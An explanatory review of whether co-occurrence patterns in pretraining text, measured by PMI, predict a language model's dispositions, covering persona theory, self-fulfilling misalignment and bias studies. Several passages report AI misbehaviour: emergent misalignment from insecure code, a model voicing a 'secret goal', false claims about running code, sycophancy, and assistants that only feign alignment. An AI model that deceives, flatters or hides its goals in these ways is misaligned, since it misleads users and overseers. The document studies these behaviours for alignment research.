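# Predicting How Co-occurrence Patterns in Pretraining Text Generalize into Model Dispositions

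## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models learn to write by predicting how existing text continues. This text, the pretraining corpus, comes largely from the web, with books, academic papers and computer code added. Some things often appear together in such a corpus, such as doctors and hospitals, pirates and ships, and, in much fiction and commentary, artificial intelligence and deceit. Anyone who has the corpus can count these patterns. It is harder to tell whether the counts can be used to predict how an assistant built from that corpus will behave, and researchers have only recently begun to test this.

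If AI characters in a pretraining corpus often deceive people, will an assistant trained on that corpus deceive its users? *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the worry that text depicting AIs acting against human interests may make the models trained on it less aligned, that is, less inclined to act as people want them to.

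The premise has some support. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall and tag the decisions of robots and AIs in science fiction. Across 13,058 moments in 783 works, the most common tags for the machine's behaviour in problematic decisions were "lacks empathy" (18.4%) and "deceptive" (12.0%). Three people labelled a small set of questions from six works, and the fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time. These figures depend on the language model's imperfect recall (its summary of *The Terminator* gets Skynet's motive wrong), and it was prompted specifically for works in which a machine behaves notably well or badly.

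Fiction is also only part of a pretraining corpus. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that real examples of chatbots in pretraining text overwhelmingly show aligned behaviour, while expert commentary focuses on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and, to a lesser extent, on power-seeking and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). The same corpus therefore contains both fictional computers that lie and transcripts of helpful chatbots, and the frequency of the fictional computers is not enough to predict which an assistant will resemble.

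### How a corpus becomes an assistant

In pretraining, a developer splits documents into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts a model's numerical parameters until it predicts each next token well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the manner of that text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example of a story continued by a Claude base model made by their employer, Anthropic. In the opening, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. A good continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda does not know, so learning to predict text can teach a model a great deal about character.

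A base model is hard to use because it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate sample dialogues (supervised finetuning), then to prefer the better of two answers (preference training). They often add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well on some test. Many developers now insert midtraining, a stage on more specialised documents, between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase, typically one that mixes code, mathematics and instruction-style text with general data.

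The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. The data includes up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the same family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Post-training may still have a large influence, because it comes last and works directly on the kind of dialogue that users will have. The stages also overlap in content. The Olmo 3 midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so a count that covers only pretraining misses some of the text in which assistant-like behaviour first appears in large amounts.

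Post-training produces, among other things, a character. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) define a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because their values stay the same and the situation accounts for the differences. The assistant persona is the character that a model presents by default in conversation. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the AI assistant as a whole system, which matters here because a corpus might shape the character without shaping everything the system does.

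A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, and researchers measure it as a rate. Tice and colleagues used a language model to help write 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own goals while it appears otherwise. They measure the disposition as the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight ways of laying out the prompt. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) instead let models answer freely and have another model judge the answers. Their "persona elicitation rate" is the share of answers in a given subject area that show the trait. A model could score high by one method and low by the other, so the question "Will it deceive?" can't be answered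 until someone specifies the test.

### Counting what goes together

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, which may be a document, a paragraph or a window of a few words. Raw counts of this mislead, because common words co-occur with everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought to the study of word association:

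PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) is the share of documents that contain x, p(y) the share that contain y, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. If x and y occurred independently, p(x, y) would equal p(x) times p(y), so the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be 0.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 contain an AI character, 50,000 mention deception, and 2,000 do both. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 500 documents. The observed count is four times that, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. If only 250 documents contained both, half the number expected by chance, the PMI would be −1. For comparison, *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) reports an average PMI of 5.78 for familiar two-word concepts in a large collection of books, and −1.03 for a set of deliberately novel noun phrases.

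The PMI of 2 means that documents with an AI character are four times as likely to mention deception as documents overall (20% against 5%). The other 80% of the AI documents do not mention it, so a strong association is compatible with a corpus in which most AIs are honest, or at least in which the subject rarely comes up. PMI can also be high for a rare term on very little evidence. If an invented robot's name occurs in a single document, and that document has an AI character in it, the name's PMI with AI characters is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. This is far above the value for deception, which is based on two thousand documents.

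A high PMI is also hard to interpret. Church and Hanks found that words with high PMI are usually related in sense, as the verb "drink" is to its object "coffee". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), which reviews that work, asks whether related words also usually have high PMI, and how well PMI tracks plausibility. For dispositions, the gap between PMI and plausibility is wide, because a story in which a computer lies to its crew, a news item about software that detects fraud, and an essay on why AIs must never deceive each add one to the joint count.

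### Three levels of association

It helps to keep apart three things that "association" can mean.

The calculation above measures which *words appear together*. It takes little compute and works on trillions of tokens, but it doesn't capture who did what to whom.

*Traits that a text ascribes to a kind of character* are counted by character, for example how often AI characters deceive compared with characters in general. A person or a model has to read the passage and decide who the deceiver is. The tags in *SciFi-Benchmark* are an attempt at this, although they come from recollection of the works and not from a corpus.

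*Traits that go together across speakers.* People who slip security holes into code may, on average, be more spiteful than people who do not. Suppose that of 10,000 forum users, 200 plant such holes, 500 are spiteful and 40 are both. If the traits were independent, we would expect 10 users to have both, so the PMI is again 2. But a user may post the code in one document and the insults in another, so counting how often the related words appear in the same document could give zero. A model can still learn the connection if style, a user name or some other cue links a speaker's posts, because, as Minder and colleagues point out, inferring a consistent persona makes that speaker's text easier to predict.

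A search for "AI" and "deception" could overlook text that shapes an AI assistant's behavior, because stories about humans can shape it too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes finetuning GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a user who turned rude, and in none with a user who stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the figure with rude users was 0.9%. Because the finetuning set was small and concentrated, the experiment does not establish that a few such stories scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text would have any effect.

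### From the corpus to behaviour

Even a perfect co-occurrence count, at any level, describes only the text. To forecast an assistant's behaviour from it, we have to assume that the pattern passes into the model's internal representations, that the assistant persona draws on those representations, and that the persona's traits still show in behaviour after post-training. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

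The link from corpus to representations has the most exact evidence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) started from the observation that words close together in a taxonomy, such as tree and plant, co-occur more often than distant ones. They derived from this that the main directions of variation in a model's word vectors should separate broad branches first, such as animals from plants, and finer ones afterwards, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report that the co-occurrence of the two halves of a fact, such as France and Paris, correlates strongly with how simply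 the model encodes the relation between them. Neither study tests whether a trait such as deceit attaches to a type of character by the same rule.

A model may represent a lying computer in detail, as a novelist does, without its assistant persona ever speaking as one, so something else must determine which characters the assistant takes after. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, helpful characters began to talk about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant picked up the habit of talking about bees more readily. It also took on more from characters with ties to elite universities than from otherwise identical characters with ties to less selective ones. If traits transfer by resemblance, a forecaster needs to know which characters the assistant resembles, and the label "AI" is only one clue. Marks and colleagues propose a general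 theory of this, in which post-training selects and refines a persona that the model already learned in pretraining.

Post-training can then weaken, preserve or reverse the dispositions a model acquired in pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AIs, the base model's misalignment rate rose from 45% to 51%, but after identical post-training that model had a lower rate than the one trained without the additions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* raises the possibility that a sincerely aligned assistant and one that only pretends to be aligned would give the same answers during post-training. The training would then have nothing to correct, and the model would keep whichever character it had at the start.

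### Forecast and explanation

Much of the writing on this subject explains behaviour that someone has already observed. For example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". The researchers trace this answer to AI characters in the pretraining text, because the paperclip-making machine is a stock figure in discussions of AI takeover and nothing in post-training would plausibly reward that goal. Their explanation is very likely right, but it would have fit "escaping onto the internet" or "ruling the world" equally well, since the pretraining text contains those characters too.

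Unlike an explanation made after the fact, a forecast must be recorded before anyone measures the behaviour, and it must include a measurable rate. For example, a forecast could be that, of two assistants with the same post-training, the one whose corpus has a PMI of 2 between AI characters and deception will choose the deceptive option at least five percentage points more often than the one whose corpus has a PMI of 0. The five-point figure cannot be derived from the PMI formula. Similarly, if 20% of AI documents mention deception, it does not follow that the assistant will deceive 20% of the time. Earlier cases are needed to estimate how corpus statistics translate into rates of behaviour.

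A prediction must also be more accurate than a simple baseline. If a developer's last assistant chose the deceptive option in 4% of cases, one can forecast about 4% for the next assistant without examining any corpus. A method based on co-occurrence counts adds nothing if it can't beat that forecast, even if its explanation is plausible.

A line that fits existing results well can be less accurate at predicting new ones. Mukherjee and colleagues finetuned five models on answers with a bad trait in one subject and measured the same trait in other subjects. When they pooled all the models, a line fitted the results very well in each of 14 pairs of subjects, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.9. They then fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was still 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement),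 but it fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice, which is useful but well below what the pooled fit would suggest. Their predictor was the trait's rate in the subject the model had trained on, so neither result shows how well behaviour can be predicted from the corpus.

A relationship that predicts well in one setting may need to be refitted in another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that the effects of telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a retiree in India, can be "predictable without being portable". When the prompts were reworded, new measurements outperformed the rescaled old ones in all six comparisons, though the old pattern often remained usable after other changes to the prompt. The corresponding test for a forecast from corpus counts is to write down the prediction, then check it on a new corpus and a new model.

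## Why patterns in text might become traits of a model

Counting how often AI characters deceive people helps a forecaster only if training can turn that pattern into behaviour. The usual account of how it could do so starts from the fact that pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the next token.

### Why it pays to know who is speaking

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. The model can lower the penalty by using anything in the earlier text that narrows down what comes next, and the speaker's identity narrows it down a great deal.

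To see the size of the gain, suppose two kinds of programmer post equally often on a forum, and some of their code is insecure, meaning it has a flaw an attacker could exploit.

| | Careful speakers | Malicious speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all speakers | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a code sample is insecure | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Chance that a piece of advice is harmful | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Overall, 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5% of the samples are insecure. Suppose one user posts an insecure sample and then a second sample. A model that doesn't track the speaker still assigns a 12.5% probability to insecure code, so its loss is 3 bits if the second sample is also insecure. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of user assigns 53%, because the first sample shows that this user is probably malicious, and its loss is 0.9 bits. Averaged over all the second samples from users whose first was insecure,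 tracking the speaker lowers the loss by about 0.7 bits per sample. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters towards internal machinery that lowers the loss in this way.

The same incentive leads a model to link traits. If the user who posted insecure code next posts advice about medicines, a model that tracks speakers should assign harmful advice a much higher probability than it did before the code, even though code and medicine share almost no vocabulary. The model can use one internal variable for malice in both predictions, but this is more efficient only if the two traits do occur together and some cue links the two posts.

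### From simulators to the Persona Selection Model

A model that can continue anyone's text has no obvious character of its own. This point is central to *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. At the time, the best-known language model was GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. Earlier theory about advanced AI had mostly imagined an agent with a goal. janus compared a text predictor to a law of physics, which applies equally to rocks and to agents with opposite values. On this view, the network is a simulator, and the characters in its output are "simulacra". A good predictor can produce characters with any goal, and it can portray foolish characters as accurately as clever ones.

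Chatbots complicate this, because their developers push the network towards one character. According to *Preface to simulacra and simulators*, which looks back on janus's early work, developers first prompt a base model to simulate a chatbot, so that post-training can shape that character with rewards and punishments.

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) sees a problem in how little developers specified about what a chatbot is like before training with rewards begins. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist suggests that people chose some of the assistant's salient qualities early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, and that models filled in the rest. One reader compared this to co-writing a dialogue in which your character is an alien called a xyzzy. You know its planet, its climate and some typical remarks, but not what it thinks of video games, so you invent something and build on it.

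A language model fills such gaps with material from its corpus, much of which is about people. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes reports having run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Developers had no obvious reason to reward this claim, so it probably came from text about people, who do wear clothes and make deliveries.

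The Persona Selection Model (PSM) turns these ideas into a theory of training. Marks and colleagues, who claim no originality for the underlying ideas, state it in steps:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas. This includes various hypotheses about the assistant, for example that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates the distribution. Each training example pairs a prompt with an answer. Hypotheses on which the assistant would give that answer gain weight, and hypotheses on which it would not lose weight.
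3. The result is a new distribution, not one fixed character, so the conversation can still shift it.
4. The assistant persona largely determines how the finished system behaves, so a forecaster should ask what that persona would do.

The third step explains why a user can break safety training by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Each example is more evidence that this assistant complies with everything. PSM allows that a model can learn skills that no persona in the corpus has, such as the syntax for calling a software tool. It also allows that a model sometimes drops out of character, and that the persona may not explain everything the system does.

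### One sample of insecure code

The forum numbers show how the second step works. Suppose that before post-training the model's hypotheses about the assistant match the forum, with a weight of 0.9 on "careful" and 0.1 on "malicious". A developer then trains it on one sample in which the assistant writes insecure code for no stated reason. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on "malicious" is

P(malicious | insecure) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

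Before the sample, the expected rate of harmful advice was 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9%. Afterwards it was 0.36 × 0.01 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 38.8%, even though the sample contained no advice. This is how PSM explains emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

The calculation also connects PSM to co-occurrence counts. The rate of harmful advice rose by a factor of 5.6, and log₂ 5.6, about 2.5, is the PMI between insecure code and harmful advice across the forum's speakers. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule and sees one sample, the new rate is always the old rate times 2 to the power of the PMI. Such a learner is the best possible case for forecasting from co-occurrence, but the forecaster still has to count traits by speaker.

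If both kinds of speaker wrote insecure code equally often, whether 5% or 80% of the time, each sample would fit both hypotheses equally well. The weight on "malicious" would stay at 0.1, and the forecast for harmful advice at 6.9%, after any number of samples. PSM therefore predicts that a bad habit will spread to other behaviour only if it is more common among bad characters than among good ones.

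An innocent reason for the code has almost the same effect. Suppose the user asks for insecure code to show a security class. Careful speakers might now write it 70% of the time and malicious ones 80%. The weight on "malicious" rises only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.63) = 0.11, and expected harmful advice to 7.6%, although the code is the same. Developers can use this effect by rewriting training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They report that models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested.

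Evidence can also build up from samples that look harmless, so someone checking the data one line at a time would find nothing to remove. In an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi (2026) discusses a model that began to identify as Adolf Hitler after training on details that matched him, such as his favourite soup or composer. If each detail were only three times as likely for Hitler as for people in general, and the details were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds that the person described was Hitler by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

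The weak point of such calculations is the choice of hypotheses. Much insecure code comes from people who mean well but don't know better. Suppose a third of the careful speakers are really beginners of this kind, who write insecure code 60% of the time and give harmful advice only 1% of the time. The same sample now raises expected harmful advice to 17%, less than half the earlier figure. If finetuning on insecure code had left models' advice unchanged, a defender of PSM could have cited these beginners and counted the result as a success for PSM.

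Real training also doesn't follow Bayes' rule closely, so the arithmetic predicts the direction of a change better than its size. With the original numbers, a second insecure sample would raise the weight on "malicious" to 0.97, and a handful more would make it practically certain. In actual finetuning, a sample's effect also depends on settings that the formula leaves out, such as the size of each adjustment and the number of passes through the data. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that finetuning simply conditions a predictor on new evidence.

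### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Early in post-training, a model learns that the assistant is an AI. If the assistant then picks up the traits of AIs in the pretraining text, stories and essays about treacherous machines could do harm before any developer trains it on examples of bad behavior. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind writing as TurnTrout, named this worry "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025).

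In the forum example, such text would raise the starting weight on "malicious". Doubling that weight from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the expected rate of harmful advice from 6.9% to 12.8%, and halving it to 0.05 would lower the rate to 4%. If the hypothesis is right, then with post-training held fixed, adding depictions of misaligned AIs should make the assistant less aligned, and removing them should make it more aligned. Combined with PSM, the hypothesis implies that adding depictions of admirable AIs should help too. The effect should also depend on who misbehaves, so a story about a lying computer should change an AI assistant more than the same story about a lying pirate.

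In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the idea still "pretty hypothetical". A commenter on TurnTrout's post proposed finetuning a small model on gloomy documents about AI to see whether it became more misaligned. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more interesting to scatter "doom text" randomly through the pretraining data and see whether the effect stayed strong.

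Even within PSM, extra text about bad AIs can make the final assistant better by teaching the model what bad AIs do, which makes them easier to rule out. Suppose the added text doubles the weight on "malicious" to 0.2, but also teaches the model that malicious speakers write secure code 5% of the time instead of 20%. Before post-training, this model's expected rate of harmful advice is 12.8%, against 6.9% for the model without the added text. After one training sample of secure code, the rates fall to 1.8% and 2.3% respectively. This would fit the result from Tice and colleagues in which the model trained on more text about misaligned AIs scored worse as a base model and better after post-training. One participant in the discussion of *the void* made a similar case, guessing that Claude Opus behaves as it does partly because it has richer expectations about misaligned behaviour. So a forecaster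 who knows only how much text about bad AIs a corpus contains can't be sure whether that text will make the final assistant better or worse.

### Rival accounts

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of what nostalgebraist had written, but doubted that discussing misalignment does much to cause it, because post-training overrides the effect of the pretraining text. Hubinger's toy model has one good persona and one bad one. More discussion of misalignment might shift their relative weight by "a couple bits or so", and post-training then applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. The forum numbers support this if training obeys Bayes' rule. Two bits multiply the odds of "malicious" by four, but one sample of secure code, which careful speakers write 95% of the time and malicious ones 20%, multiplies the odds by 0.21 and more than cancels the shift. The AI Futures Project,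 a forecasting group, likewise considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. If this is right, two models with different pretraining text about AI should become more alike as developers give them more of the same post-training.

The cancellation works only on samples that the two personas would handle differently, so it would not remove an assistant that merely pretends to be aligned. If malicious speakers also wrote secure code 95% of the time while developers were watching, each sample would multiply the odds by 1, and even a million samples would not change the two bits. In reply to Hubinger, Vivek Hebbar expected training to be "extremely non-Bayesian" and thought that the argument from pressure reduced the concern by a factor of about two at best.

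janus's reply was that post-training can transform an influence from the corpus without erasing it. The example was Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which left a large trace in later corpora. If developers penalise every mention of Sydney, a model that knows about Sydney may learn to hide the knowledge, and the habit of hiding things may spread. On this view the difference between two corpora would survive post-training but turn up somewhere other than where the developers had trained.

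Sycophancy offers a rough test on existing models. If it comes from the corpus, base models should already flatter people, and if it comes from reinforcement learning, it should grow as that training goes on. In a discussion under *the void*, one participant who had blamed reinforcement learning partly conceded after looking at the published measurements. On one measure, larger base models from Google and Anthropic were already sycophantic, though OpenAI's were not, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from human ratings changed the score by less than 5%. On another measure, the change was from about 20% to 30%. Another participant countered that developers have trained much harder for user approval since 2024, and that OpenAI's own account basically confirms that reinforcement learning caused its well-known sycophancy incident. The answer seems to vary with the model and the amount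 of training. The comparison is also less clear for recent models, because a corpus that contains the output of earlier chatbots carries some of their post-training with it.

Another possibility is that **documents only make a topic salient**. A model trained on many texts about AI deception may simply bring deception up more readily, or recognise the deceptive option in a multiple-choice question, without taking on a deceptive character. In that case the effect should depend on the amount of text about deception rather than its moral, so essays on why AIs must never deceive would do as much damage as stories in which AIs deceive. The effect should also fade on tests that never raise the topic. PSM predicts instead that the two kinds of text will push the model in opposite directions. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues as evidence of this pattern, though the post-trained model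 that improved after extra text about misaligned AIs does not fit PSM easily.

The model may also have drives that belong to no persona. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, since networks that began with random parameters and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Marks and colleagues describe how something similar could happen inside an assistant. Suppose that a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive its users even though neither character lied, and a forecaster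 could not have predicted this by counting the liars in the corpus.

They also report a result that a pure text predictor should not produce. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message announcing a coin flip. Heads meant the assistant would get a probability puzzle, and tails meant it would have to plan the poisoning of a city's water. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote even when it was not writing as the assistant. The network may have a drive of its own, or the assistant's preferences may be affecting what the model writes in other voices.

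If such drives matter, behaviour should follow whatever training rewarded, even where no character in the corpus acts that way, and corpus-based forecasts should get worse as developers scale up reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues had not noticed PSM becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. In April 2026 nostalgebraist wrote that assistant personas "seem increasingly incoherent", and labelled this a subjective observation. Both are impressions and cannot settle the question. Marks and colleagues argue against large separate drives on the grounds that training tends to reuse existing machinery, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes, and that simulating a helpful person is an easy way to satisfy most post-training objectives.

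The last rival explanation is that **training finds the simplest change of weights**, regardless of which traits go together in the corpus. Some habits of finished assistants do look like shortcuts rather than parts of anyone's character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned privately that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues trace this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. They suspect a failed attempt to portray a consistent character, but a crude adjustment that made "No" more likely would explain it as well. Emergent misalignment could have a similar cause. Making all answers worse may take a smaller change to the network than making only the code worse. In that case, training a model to write bad code would also make it give bad advice, even if no speaker in the corpus had ever combined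 the two.

PSM and the simplicity account are hard to tell apart using ordinary models, because pretraining on the corpus also determines which changes are small. Separating them would require pretraining two models on corpora that differ only in whether insecure code and harmful advice come from the same speakers or unrelated ones. If both models were then finetuned identically on insecure code, PSM predicts that only the model whose corpus linked insecure code to harmful advice would give worse advice, while the simplicity account predicts that both would.

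## Comparing counts in the corpus with what models do

Several developers have published both their models and the training text. Researchers can therefore count how often an association appears in the text, measure the matching behaviour in the model, and check whether the two are correlated.

The approach is older than chatbots. As *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) recounts, Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort, for example, names together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their test replaced reaction time with the closeness of two word vectors. Vectors trained on large public corpora, such as Wikipedia and Google News, consistently reproduced the human biases. For example, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than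 African-American names were, a result that *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed with larger word lists.

This is good evidence that prejudice in writing affects what a machine learns from it, but weaker evidence that it affects how the machine behaves. Nava and Wyart explain that word2vec approximately compresses a table of PMI values, so testing its vectors is close to testing the counts. A language model does much more with its text, and could in principle learn a stereotype without favouring it in its output.

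### Stereotypes over the course of training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. It uses pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference.

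They then used the corpus to score each pair. For the Italian example, the score is the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" minus the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent", where two words co-occur if they are within 40 words of each other. If "Italy" appeared near "lazy" twice as often as expected by chance, and near "diligent" half as often, the score would be 1 − (−1) = 2. Models also favour common words, so the comparison controls for word frequency and sentence length.

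In untrained models the two scores were unrelated. From step 2,000 onwards they correlated significantly in both OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia 1B, an older open model. In OLMo 2 the correlation rose sharply, then stayed fairly level through the rest of pretraining and midtraining, and post-training largely preserved it.

The stereotypes also appeared early. On one set of 1,677 pairs, the bias score of OLMo 2 1B rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, with the steepest rise in the first 7% of pretraining. General language ability improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn the co-occurrences that make it fluent without also learning the prejudices in them. Many measures rise early in training, so the fact that these two rose together is weak evidence for this. The correlation across individual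 pairs is stronger evidence because it links particular stereotypes to particular counts.

Post-training changed the preferences only modestly, and not always in the same direction. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. Stereotypes about race weakened slightly in all three. The researchers took the versions of each model from before and after post-training, disrupted how each version processed the word for the stereotyped group, and then copied in internal activity from the other version. This restored the preference about as well as the version's own activity did, so post-training seems to have left the mechanism behind the preference in place.

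This is encouraging for a forecaster, but the test measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and an assistant's answers can differ from that preference. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test, bias scores could be near zero even for models that preferred stereotyped sentences, partly because the smaller models kept choosing the same answer letter.

Chance also limits what any count can predict. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters, among other things. The overall bias score varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. No corpus statistic could have predicted these differences, because the corpus never changed. The physical-appearance category has only 72 pairs, so a gap of 19.4 points amounts to 14 pairs.

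These correlations compare many stereotypes within one model, but a developer choosing between two corpora needs to know which will produce the more biased model. The closest evidence comes from 25 models that differ only in their data. When researchers removed Reddit from one corpus, gender bias fell on both main tests, but race bias rose on one and fell on the other. In another comparison, models trained on either of two corpora alone had bias scores of 61.0% and 61.9%, while a model trained on a mixture of the two, with the second making up three quarters, scored 63.5%. Counts in a mixture normally fall between those of its parts, so a forecast based on them would have been too low. The excess is small enough that chance may explain some of it.

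### Facts, years and tenses

Facts are easier to count than stereotypes because they have definite subjects and objects. Merullo and colleagues measured how simply a model encodes a relation, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, by testing whether one linear formula could turn the model's representation of any musician into its representation of that musician's instrument. They also used such formulas to edit the model's representation of, say, Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", and recorded how often the edits worked.

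Across 24 kinds of fact, the success rate correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Nearly perfect linear encoding appeared once the average pair in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. This held whether the model reached that number early or late in pretraining.

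Co-occurrence counts match the model's answers less well. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and edits to them worked 44% of the time, yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation in 84% of cases. The correlation is also between averages for whole relations. When the researchers tried to estimate from the model's internals how often a particular subject and object had appeared together, they did little better than guessing the average.

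Most of these comparisons yield a ranking, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that counts can predict one behaviour as a specific year. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years, and checked whether a past-tense verb was more likely to follow than a present or future one. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. In 13 base models, it was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

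They then calculated the same year from samples of OLMo 2's pretraining (first-stage) and midtraining (second-stage) text. One calculation counted only the exact phrase followed by a verb, while the other counted any year and verb tense that appeared in the same sentence.

| Source of the implied year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
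| Exact phrase in the text | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same sentence in the text | 2017 | 2023 |

Both counts predicted that the implied year would be later in the second stage than in the first, and their second-stage predictions were within a year of the models' implied year. In the first stage, the simple co-occurrence count was four or five years too early, while the exact-phrase count was off by one or two years.

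The pretraining counts did not predict the models' answers when the researchers asked directly for the year. After the first stage, the models gave years around 2015 or 2016, although the most common year in their data was 2008. After supervised finetuning, both gave 2023, the most common year in the finetuning dialogues. When van Adrichem and colleagues finetuned the smaller model on dialogues with every year moved 200 years later, it gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses still switched at 2022. Pretraining counts therefore predicted the model's use of tense, while finetuning counts predicted the year it stated. If dispositions work the same way, an assistant's account of its own values could follow the finetuning data while its less deliberate habits follow the corpus.

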